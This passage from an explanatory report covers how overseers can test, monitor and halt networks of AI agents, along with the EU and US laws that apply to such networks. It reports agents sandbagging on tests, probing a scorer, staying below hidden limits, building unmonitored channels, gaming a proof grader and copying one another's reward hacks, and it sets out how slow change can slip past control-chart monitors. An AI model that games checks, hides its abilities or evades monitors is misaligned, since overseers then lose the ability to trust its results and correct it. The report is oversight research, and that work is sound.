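5. Give each member the network's whole budget on the listed tasks, and cross off any that a member now solves.
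6. Run the network several more times on what remains, and keep only the tasks that it solves reliably.

Suppose that a test of 100 tasks gives these invented results:

| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Solved by the best member | 55 |
| Solved by at least one member | 70 |
| Solved by the network | 82 |
| Solved by the network and by no member | 14 |
| Of those 14, solved by a member with the network's whole budget | 9 |
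| Collective gain | 5 |

The network solves 27 more tasks than its best member, but only 5 of these show a collective gain. Sending each task to the right member could have added 15, but the network solved only 68 of the 70 tasks that some member could do, which leaves a gain of 13. Extra computation accounts for the other 9 (13 + 9 + 5 = 27). Routing can also be the largest source of gain in practice. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, scores on tasks that needed an outside resource depended on whether one capable agent was present and another agent asked it.

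The last two steps matter because members can fail by bad luck. If four members each solve a task in 30% of attempts, all four fail on their first attempt 24% of the time, so the task wrongly appears to be beyond them. Even after the reruns, 5 tasks out of 100 is a rough estimate, and the true share could be from about 2% to 11%.

The count also leaves out improvements in reliability. *TeamBench* (2026) compared teams with single agents in 472 cases, and on its fitted curve the gain from using a team peaks at 7.6 points, where the single agent scores 54%. A network that raised success on such tasks from half the time to nearly always would be much more useful, but none of those tasks would count as a collective gain because a member can already solve them sometimes.

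A group of agents may outperform a single agent partly because its members have different tools. An overseer can check this by giving one agent all the tools. In an exploratory part of *TeamBench* with five tasks, teams whose members had different tools could still outscore a single agent with full access, but only with one of the three models.

To show that a network is general, the overseer also has to check each domain separately, and 100 tasks are too few for that. With 20 domains, there would be only five tasks in each. Suppose a network succeeds 90% of the time in every domain and passes a domain by solving at least four of the five tasks. It would pass any one domain 92% of the time but all 20 only 18% of the time, so the test would usually fail a network that should pass. With 50 tasks per domain and the same 80% pass mark, the network would pass all 20 about 83% of the time, but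 this would require 1,000 tasks, not counting repeats.

A network also needs retesting after it goes into use, because it can improve through shared memory even if its models don't change. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) describes a group of agents that plans delivery routes, in which the checkers save verified routes for reuse. Testers should test the network with the memory it has built up, because a fresh copy would show only what the network could do on its first day.

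### How the harness and the agents' effort affect the score

A member's score depends on its harness, the software that runs a model through a test and controls what it can see and remember. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% on a set of puzzles with a harness that treats all models alike, but 90% with one that helps it keep track of what it has already tried.

The two harnesses effectively make one model two different agents. If a tester ran the members with the standard harness and then connected copies that used the better one, the network could score 30 points higher than its members without any agent helping another. Testers should therefore give each member the best harness that the network can use. A fixed standard harness is still useful for comparing results from different dates, but a danger test should use the best harness available because an attacker would use it.

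Agents may also hold back during a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to learn how a scorer worked, so it is unwise to assume that agents ignore how people evaluate them. In the example, suppose that members could have solved 12 of the 14 tasks but solved only 9 because they tried less hard alone. The true collective gain would be 2 tasks instead of 5. If the whole network held back, the test could show no gain at all. An overseer can compare test results with the network's success on similar paid work, where it has more reason to do its best.

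A network can also underperform without any agent intending it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* notes that a team can hold back its most expert member. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks an ability.

### Looking for a core in the interaction graph

An overseer who can't test every possible coalition can test the groups of agents that work together most. To find them, the overseer can draw an interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and each exchange is a line.

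Community-detection algorithms find such groups. A common kind compares the exchanges inside a group with the number that chance would produce, given how active its members are. If the network has m exchanges, L of them inside the group, and the group's members account for d of the 2m ends, the excess is

L/m − (d/2m)².

Suppose the agents in a network send 1,000 messages in a week. Five of them send 300 messages to one another and exchange 100 with outsiders. Each message has two ends, a sender and a recipient, so the five account for 700 of the 2,000 ends, or 35%. If the ends were paired at random, about 12% of all messages (0.35²) would be within the group, but the actual share is 30%. The algorithm searches for the division of the network into groups that makes this excess, summed over all groups, as large as possible.

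The overseer checks whether the group is stable by comparing its membership from week to week. This is harder with agents than with people, because owners delete, copy and restart agents. If the owner replaces three of the five with copies under new names, only two of the eight names appear in both weeks, although the group may work as before. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect that methods designed for human social networks will need to track agents' capabilities and identities as well as their connections.

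The graph also has to include shared files and memory. The Hugging Face agents coordinated through a message board, so a graph of direct messages could have missed much of what they did.

In an open network, usually nobody can see all the connections between agents. An owner with 10% of the agents, scattered at random, sees about 19% of the connections, because it sees a connection if it owns the agent at either end. To see every connection within a fully connected group of five, it must own at least four of the five agents, which has a chance of under 0.05%. A market operator could combine all the owners' logs, but it would still miss exchanges outside the market.

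A dense group may not be capable of much, since two agents stuck in an endless negotiation also exchange many messages. An overseer can use the graph to decide which groups to test for general capability, but it is a poor way to find a small group that can do one dangerous thing, because that may take only a few messages, as the bank's leak did.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

An overseer who can't see inside the agents can still look for changes in them by asking questions. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask each agent the same questions at different dates, repeating each question many times. A program turns the answers into vectors, averages them for each question, and places every agent at every date on a map where agents with similar answers lie close together. To judge whether an agent has moved further than chance would explain,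 the test repeatedly shuffles its old and new answers between the two dates and measures how far the agent appears to move each time. A less resource-intensive version tests whether a whole group has moved.

They tried this on 99 simulated members of the US Congress, whose answers were based on the real members' tweets at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. The largest shifts on public health questions came in the two years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Answers about sweets and chocolate showed no such pattern, which suggests that the test detected more than general drift.

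In simulations, the test for single agents raised a false alarm in 5–10% of cases where nothing had changed. An overseer who tested 1,000 agents every day would get 50 to 100 false alarms a day. Averaging over the network reduces the number of false alarms, but *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that it can hide real changes. If one agent in a hundred goes from solving 20% of hacking tasks to solving 80%, the average rises by only 0.6 percentage points.

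The method can detect that answers have changed, but not why, or whether they are better. Even the group version compares the members' separate answers. If a better orchestrator lets the same agents do something new together, those answers may not change, so the overseer should also question the network as a whole.

A new base model can look like emergence, because many agents improve on the same day. The overseer can separate the two by testing old and new parts in every combination. In this invented example, the network's score has risen from 60 to 75:

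| | Old orchestrator | New orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Old models | 60 | 62 |
| New models | 72 | 75 |

The new models alone add 12 points and the new orchestrator alone adds 2. The remaining point appears only when the network has both. This test requires the old versions, which the owners of an open network may have no reason to keep.

### Measuring synergy

Information theory offers another way to ask whether a group is more than its members. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example that uses the exclusive-or operation. Three agents each see one fair coin flip, which they record as 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. An agent that knows one flip can only guess. Two agents that share their flips can still only guess, because the third flip is equally likely to make the total odd or even. All three together know the answer for certain. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the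 flips and Y is the answer,

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = 0, but I(Y; X₁, X₂, X₃) = 1 bit.

Information that exists only in the combination is called synergistic. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that people should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. For two agents, they divide the information about the answer into four parts:

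I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic.

If both agents know a one-bit answer, the whole bit is redundant. If each agent sees a different coin flip and the answer is whether the two flips differ, the whole bit is synergistic. In other cases the result depends on how the tester defines redundancy, because there are four unknown parts and only three equations. One common definition compares how much each agent alone knows about the answer and counts the smaller amount as redundant. If the answer has two independent bits and each agent knows a different one, this definition counts one bit as redundant and one as synergistic, even though the agents have no knowledge in common and what they know just adds up.

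Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied such measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted in the same way, the total swung back and forth, so they did better with different roles. One of his tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses predict it:

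I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next),

where V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess. A positive value suggests synergy. To rule out chance, Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones, including some that kept each agent's own pattern but broke the timing between agents.

Across 600 runs, the combined evidence for synergy was very strong. But only about 3.5% of individual runs were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, and an overseer usually has only one network to judge. Synergy alone also didn't predict success. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as different roles combined with a shared goal. He did not try to show that the groups could outperform a single agent.

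Synergy is also harder to measure in large networks. The full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers usually examine pairs or trios. Testing pairs would find nothing in the three-coin example, and testing every trio in a network of 1,000 agents would take about 166 million tests. For now, synergy measures are better suited to studying how small groups work than to providing warnings about large ones.

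### Thresholds and trends

A network's ability may rise so steadily that no date stands out as the day it became general. An overseer then has to choose between a fixed threshold and a watch on the trend. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, show that each has a serious weakness. A control chart raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside

μ ± kσ,

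where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over some earlier period, and k sets how sensitive the chart is.

In one simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. A monitoring chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised false alarms because the agents were keeping up with the changes. A chart that recalculated its baseline from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided this. One agent was then made to give the others useless replies up to 75% of the time. The second chart caught this agent when the change took 10 steps but mostly missed it when the change took 800, even though the slower change did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

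The same thing can happen when ability rises slowly, even if nobody intends to evade the monitor. Suppose that a network's weekly success rate normally varies by 3 points, that the chart uses k = 3, and that its baseline is the average of the previous ten weeks. If the network improves by half a point a week, its score stays about 3 points above that average, well within the limit of 9. After a year it has gained 26 points, probably without triggering an alarm. A fixed baseline would trigger one after about 18 weeks, but harmless learning would trigger it too. Helm and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate change and catch every slow adversary.

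A fixed limit is the better choice for a dangerous ability, because a network that can carry out a serious cyberattack is just as dangerous if it learned to do so slowly or by legitimate means. For general capability, the overseer can estimate when the network will reach the threshold. Suppose that the network solves 60% of a broad set of tasks, improves by 5 points a month, and will count as general at 80%. If it is tested on 100 new tasks each month, its scores in any two months will typically differ by about 7 points through chance alone, so the improvement becomes clear only after three months, one month before the network reaches 80%. With 400 tasks a month, it becomes clear after two months.

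Agents may also learn where the limits are. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below fixed thresholds, for example by spacing out their transactions. They recommend hidden measures that change over time, like those financial auditors use. The owners should still know which abilities the rules forbid, so they can avoid building them.

Requiring two signs at once reduces false alarms. If success rates and computing use each jump by chance in 5% of weeks, an overseer who reacts to either sign alone will get a false alarm about every ten weeks. If the two are independent, they will jump together only about once in eight years, though in practice they aren't fully independent, since a new model can raise both at once. An overseer should still investigate a dangerous ability without waiting for both signs, because a network may need very little extra computing power to use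 it.

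## Monitoring and stopping a running network

Once an alarm sounds, somebody has to limit the damage, find the cause and decide when the network can return to normal. An operator can prepare a procedure for the whole sequence:

1. Record what normal activity looks like on each indicator, and set a limit.
2. When an indicator passes its limit, raise an alarm and apply a mild response that is easy to reverse.
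3. Check the alarm, then lift the response or move to a stronger one.
4. Find the cause while the affected agents are slow or idle, and preserve their logs.
5. Remove the cause and restart in stages.

A circuit breaker halts a network automatically. Tomašev and colleagues want the problem referred to overseers immediately after every halt. The network would resume full operation only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

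### Indicators and graded responses

Signs of systemic trouble include a burst of transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and the rapid creation of new tools or agents. But a bank's agents will exchange far more messages in the week when companies publish their results, so the operator should compare that week with the results week of the previous quarter.

Operators have the least time to respond when agents multiply rapidly. If every agent in a runaway group creates another every ten minutes, one agent becomes 8 in half an hour, 64 in an hour and 4,096 in two hours. A person may take an hour to respond, but a program can block new agents within seconds.

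The responses below come from Tomašev and colleagues. The triggers and the choice of who decides are illustrations.

| Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One agent makes five times its usual number of transactions | Raise its fees or limit its requests | A program |
| One group doubles its agents in an hour, or takes 30% of the computing power | Quarantine the group and cap its resources | A program, with human review within the hour |
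| The trouble spreads to other groups | Disable risky tools, such as those for self-modification, and slow all interactions | The overseer on duty |
| It keeps spreading | Pause all non-essential activity | Several overseers together |

The operator has to decide in advance which agents are essential, because during a crisis every owner will claim that its own are. An agent that orders hospital supplies might qualify. Attackers would then have a reason to target it, so it needs closer monitoring than the rest.

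Overseers also need to measure the group as a whole. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same name. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own.

### What stock market halts suggest

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades. An impact assessment from the UK Government describes three kinds used in the United States: a halt to all trading after a large fall in a share index, a halt to trading in a single share, and a price limit rule.

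A limit that triggers a halt can be set too high to help. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell 9.2%, just short of the 10% that would have stopped trading. According to IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. Exchanges lowered the limit, and falls of 7% stopped trading four times in March 2020.

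The prospect of a trading halt may also make a market less stable. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) describes a model of this "magnet effect", in which trading speeds up and prices swing more widely as the market nears the limit that triggers a halt, making a halt more likely. MIT Sloan explains that investors can't adjust their holdings if news arrives during a halt, so they have a reason to trade before it starts.

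Evidence of a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading slowed as prices approached the limit. Global Trading reports that research by the World Federation of Exchanges on market-wide halts didn't support a magnet effect either. In March 2020, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the limit. But the New York Stock Exchange reported that on three of the four days when trading halted that month, the market then settled near the 7% mark.

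Agents could rush more than human traders do, because an agent that expects a halt can send thousands of requests in the seconds before it. Graded responses give them less reason to rush, since a steadily rising fee doesn't shut anyone out at a particular moment. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing the halt on how much prices are swinging instead of how far they have fallen, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

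General halts also discourage participation after they end. The World Federation of Exchanges found that firms that normally stand ready to trade were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one share. Owners might similarly keep their agents out of a network that had recently stopped without warning.

A trading halt in a stock market gives investors time to think. A halt in an agent network should last until its overseers have diagnosed the problem, because they need that time much more than the agents do.

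### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a network has a million interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f),

where h is the share of interactions that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless interactions that it flags. Here the result is 0.9%. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about 1 harmless interaction in 110,000.

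Five reviewers could read 1,009 alarms a day at two minutes each. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate because someone has to follow the work through several agents, the operator needs about 140 reviewers. About 99% of the alarms are false, so a reviewer could dismiss them all unread and almost always be right.

A single alarm therefore shouldn't trigger drastic action. If every alarm halted an agent for the day, the operator would stop about 110 harmless agents for every harmful one. Briefly delaying one transaction does little damage even if the alarm is false.

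A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers get about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones a day. But the system then catches 81% of harmful interactions instead of 90%. The two checks should use different models, and neither should be a model the agents use, because copies of the same model tend to share mistakes and, as Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, may misbehave together.

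Reviewers can also look for clusters of alarms. If 1,000 false alarms a day fall at random on 100,000 separate groups of agents, some group will get three or more in a day only about once in two months. Three alarms from one group in a day therefore deserve immediate attention. In practice, a group that does unusual but legitimate work will set off the monitor repeatedly, so this rule will flag harmless groups more often than that. It also misses harm that takes only one interaction.

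### Overseers weaker than the agents they watch

People can't check a million interactions a day, so AI systems will have to do most of the monitoring, and weaker systems are cheaper to use. At the November prices given earlier, reading a million interactions of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200 a day with GPT-6 Luna and $4,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Tomašev and colleagues think weaker systems may be able to oversee stronger ones, but say researchers don't yet understand how safe this is as the stronger systems approach AGI. A weak overseer can work when checking an action is much easier than performing it, such as when it compares a payment with a spending limit. It is less likely to notice a flaw that a more capable agent has hidden in a long program. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is more doubtful, warning that monitoring and enforcement may not work for fast agents whose decisions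 nobody can interpret.

An operator can't tell from the number of alarms that an overseer has fallen behind. If better agents join the network and the monitor's catch rate drops from 90% to 30%, the number of daily alarms falls only from about 1,009 to 1,003. The operator can measure the catch rate by planting test cases of harmful interactions, set up so that they can do no damage. If the monitor catches 45 of 50, its true catch rate for cases of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. The planted cases have to be as subtle as anything the agents could devise, so the operator needs a strong model to write them even if a weak one does the daily monitoring.

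### Stopping work that an agent has delegated

Halting the bank's Agent A doesn't stop the work it has already handed to other agents, so the operator needs a register of delegated tasks. Each entry has to record the task, the task it came from, the agent that accepted it and where that agent is running.

Small gaps in the register can leave a lot of work running after a halt. Suppose that A splits a job into five tasks, and that the agents at the next two levels each split their task into five as well. This makes 155 delegated tasks on three levels. If the register misses 2% of handovers, a halt that follows the recorded links will leave about 8 tasks running on average. Most will be on the lowest level, because a missing link prevents the halt from reaching any task below it.

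To halt the network, the overseer should first block new delegations, because otherwise agents may hand work on faster than the overseer can stop them. Each agent then has to confirm that it has stopped, and the overseer treats a missing confirmation as a failure. An agent halfway through a transfer between two accounts should complete or reverse it before stopping, because stopping in the middle could lose the money.

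Computer systems often use leases to deal with lost connections, and a network of agents could do the same. Under a lease, permission to work on a task expires after, say, ten minutes unless the register renews it. A task that has lost its link to A then stops within ten minutes, even if nobody knows that it exists. However, a fault in the register stops every task in the network. The computers that run the agents also have to enforce the leases, which an open network can't guarantee. And no register can recall a message that has already reached a stranger.

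### Limits that agents can't see

Hidden, changing limits are meant to stop agents from staying just below them, but agents can still learn about the limits by testing them. If a fixed limit lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 transactions a minute, agents that share their results can find it in about ten tries, triggering a few halts along the way. If the operator instead picks a new limit between 600 and 1,000 every day, agents will eventually learn that staying below 600 never triggers a halt.

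It is also unclear whether hiding the limits changes behaviour. Clapham found the same slowdown whether or not the exchange had disclosed its price limits, but investors have less reason to evade a trading halt than a misbehaving agent would.

Keeping the limits secret makes the operator harder to hold to account. An owner whose agents have been stopped can't tell whether they broke a rule or whether the operator wanted to help a competitor. The operator can partly solve this by publishing the kinds of conduct that can lead to a halt, along with a hash of each day's exact limits combined with a long random string. (Without the random string, an agent could find the limits by hashing every likely number.) Some months later, the operator reveals the limits and the string, and anyone can check that they match the hash. Owners still have to wait for an explanation, so an independent auditor should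 be able to see the limits at once.

### What happened among 100 research agents

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how little time overseers may have. Paglieri, Tomašev and colleagues describe it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). According to Clark, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, including some that nobody had proved before. They had a public message board, private messages and a shared library of all accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating.

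The agents had solved 37 problems in 57 minutes when one found a flaw in the program that graded their proofs. Its fake proofs went into the library, other agents copied the method, and the grading program marked the remaining 34 problems as solved in 27 minutes. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted proof, so honest agents kept losing problems to agents that cheated.

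A circuit breaker based on speed might have missed this, because the swarm went from about 0.65 accepted proofs a minute to 1.26, and a limit set at three times the normal rate would not have stopped it. The sudden run of success on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve was a much clearer warning.

Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 opposed it, nine cheated readily and five cheated after first holding back. The other 62 never noticed it. The agents that objected warned others, filed bug reports and proposed repairs, and some stopped work in protest. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

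The five converts fit an argument that Bariach and Law make with a story about fishing boats. A hundred boats set out, and 90 turn back after a warning about whales. The other ten return with a full catch, so fewer boats are likely to turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that some agents in any open environment will misbehave, and that well-behaved agents aren't enough if the environment rewards those that misbehave. They want people to invest as seriously in agents' shared conditions and incentives as in training the agents.

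Paglieri and colleagues similarly argue, according to The Indian Express, that agents without a legitimate way to communicate will build their own channels that nobody monitors, so operators should offer attractive channels that people can audit. They also recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences, and rules that the agents help to make. OpenAI's agents improvised their own channels in both the Hugging Face attack and the posts on the German wiki, which supports the first point.

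One case shows that a cheat can take over a swarm in under half an hour, and that copies of one model can end up on opposite sides. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. But the case doesn't show how often other models or tasks would produce the same result. Nor does it show that open channels make a network safer, because nobody compared the swarm with one that lacked them. Agents learned how to commit the fraud from the same library that let them discover it.

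### Stopping the spread and restarting

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 controlled experiments that help explain why the objections failed. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and were told not to cheat to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a team's shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

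Warnings worked much better before a teammate's cheat had been marked as accepted. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the teammate's cheat had passed, and 82% cheated if it was marked "accepted". In networks of 256 agents without such labels, warnings kept cheating down to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

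Good reviewing wasn't enough to prevent cheating either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but the experiments didn't try this.

Restarting a network with fresh agents seems to remove much of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen one cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. The shared record also needs correcting, and marking a cheat as reversed after an audit isn't enough, since that only reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

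Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them involved programming. The choice of model makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

A restart can also set off the circuit breaker again, because tasks pile up during the halt. If a network receives 1,000 tasks a minute and can handle 1,200, a one-hour halt leaves 60,000 tasks waiting. The network can clear only 200 of these a minute, so it needs five hours at full speed to catch up. The operator should cancel tasks that no longer matter and let agents back in gradually.

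### Who controls the halt

A company that both runs and monitors a network has a financial reason to hesitate before halting it. If the company earns $100,000 an hour in fees, every hour of a halt costs it that much, while outsiders may bear most of the harm if the network keeps running. The company could also halt a competitor's agents on a pretext. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene.

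Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would divide the power to govern agents among different institutions, as financial markets do. For example, a platform might limit requests, an outside body might order general halts, and a third institution might hear complaints. He would judge the arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

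The number of bodies that must agree to a general halt also matters. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of being under improper control. If any one of them can order a halt, there is a 41% chance that at least one could abuse that power. If all five must agree, there is the same 41% chance that at least one could block a necessary halt. If three must agree, either failure requires at least three bodies to be under improper control, and the chance of that is below 1%.

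A vote may take too long in an emergency, so any one body could have the power to order a one-hour pause. Extending the pause would require three votes, and there would be a limit on how often each body could order one. These arrangements don't help if all five bodies depend on the market operator for their data, because an attacker would then need to capture only the operator. A government with authority over all five could also order them to silence its critics' agents or spare its own, which is a reason to place some of the bodies in other countries.

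The network could also capture its overseers. If its own agents gradually take over the monitoring, it might not need to mislead or overwhelm them. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, note that AI agents increasingly act as institutions as well as participants. The people and programs that can halt a network should therefore have their own computers and credentials, and no agent in the network should be able to change those programs, computers or credentials.

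Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* warns that even without a takeover, people may keep formal authority over the network but lose effective control. If the bank's staff can no longer produce a report or pay a supplier without the network, they will be very reluctant to stop it. The bank can test whether they can still do this work by halting its agents without warning for an hour every few months.

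## Applying laws written for single models to networks

Outside bodies can order a halt only if the law gives them authority over the network, and laws on advanced AI mostly regulate individual models. Suppose a small company sells access to a network of 40 specialist models, with an orchestrator that divides customers' tasks among them. Eight developers each trained five of the models, using 10²⁴ operations per model. (An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition, and the total is a common measure of the computing used in training.) The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training all 40 models took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold, but training each model took only a tenth of the threshold.

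The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A network that falls outside the strictest rules for models may therefore still have to follow the rules for systems.

### Which of the 40 models the EU regulates

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

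If the 40 specialists all generate language, they all meet this test, but some may still fall outside the rules because the guidelines exempt models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give eight examples of exempt models trained with 10²⁴ operations, including one that only transcribes speech. A specialist trained on a broad range of text and then tuned to review contracts would probably be in scope. Developers have fewer duties when their specialists are narrower, even if the network as a whole can do almost anything.

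Developers of general-purpose models have had four main duties since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models that were already on the market, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers who release a model as free and open source are exempt from the first two duties. None of the four requires a developer to test for dangerous abilities.

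A firm that adapts someone else's model takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If a specialist model took 10²⁴ operations in total, the firm would have to account for more than 2.5 × 10²³ of them. A firm that added 2 × 10²³ operations to a model trained with 8 × 10²³ would normally have no duties as a model provider.

### Why the EU doesn't add the models together

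The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, applies the 10²⁵ presumption to "a general-purpose AI model" and the computation used for "its training". The guidelines add up the training computation of several models in one case, when a developer merges their weights (their trained parameters). Merging 11 of the 40 specialists would produce a model over the threshold. An orchestrator only passes messages between models and leaves their weights separate, and the guidelines have no rule for adding up the training computation of models connected this way.

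The guidelines could even make the gap larger if a developer used distillation to train one new model on the answers of all 40. The developer would have to count the new model's own training and, unless the answers were publicly accessible, the computation that produced them, but not the 4 × 10²⁵ operations that went into the 40 models. The new model could have many of the network's skills and still be below the threshold.

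The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's size, training data, computation, and types of input and output. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. If one of the 40 specialised in writing code to break into computers, the Commission might be able to designate it, and its developer would then have to assess and reduce its risks. The designation would cover only that model and wouldn't require anyone to test it with the other 39.

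Designating a modest model as posing systemic risk may also become harder over time. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Their improvement does not make a network that could already break into a hospital's computers any safer.

### The network as one AI system

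The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system broadly enough to cover the orchestrator and its specialists as one system. The small company is the system's provider, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. A bank that uses the network for its work is a deployer.

In its answers, the Commission confirms that the Act has no separate category for AI agents and that its rules for systems and models apply to them, but it calls its views on agents preliminary. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, took a similar position in April 2026, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). But a general-purpose AI system has to be based on a general-purpose AI model. A network of 40 narrow models would therefore not qualify, however many purposes it served, unless its orchestrator was a general-purpose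 model.

The duties for systems depend mainly on the use the provider intends. Every provider has to avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, providers have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark AI-generated content. Much heavier duties apply to high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, but the 2026 amendments postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive areas such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

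The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk uses, published on 19 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026), treat some combinations of AI systems as a single system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, several systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and so do agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Out-Law, thinks this prevents providers from artificially splitting a system to avoid the rules. The final guidelines may differ from the draft.

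Suppose that the company markets the network to banks for deciding who gets a loan. The duties would then be roughly these:

| Party | Duties in December 2026 | Added from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose specialist | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Agree in writing what information the company needs |
| Developer of a narrow specialist | None under the model rules | Usually the same written agreement |
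| Orchestrator company | Avoid prohibited practices, tell people they are dealing with AI, mark AI-generated content | Risk management, logs, human oversight, registration |
| Bank | Avoid prohibited practices, disclose deepfakes | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep logs |

If the company sells the network for general office work and the bank decides to use it for loans, Article 25 of the Act makes the bank the provider. The bank then has to meet the duties in the third row, although it may know very little about the 40 models.

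The high-risk rules also require providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. A careful provider would therefore test how the network behaves when it interacts with outside agents. But this duty applies only to high-risk systems, so nobody has to run such a test if the same 40 models help with office work.

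### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws set a higher threshold than the EU does and have no equivalent of its rules for high-risk uses:

| Law | Who has duties | Threshold | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on systemic risk | Provider of a general-purpose model | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft and attack | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
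| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, with further duties for large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations; yearly revenue above $500 million for large developers | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developer of a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

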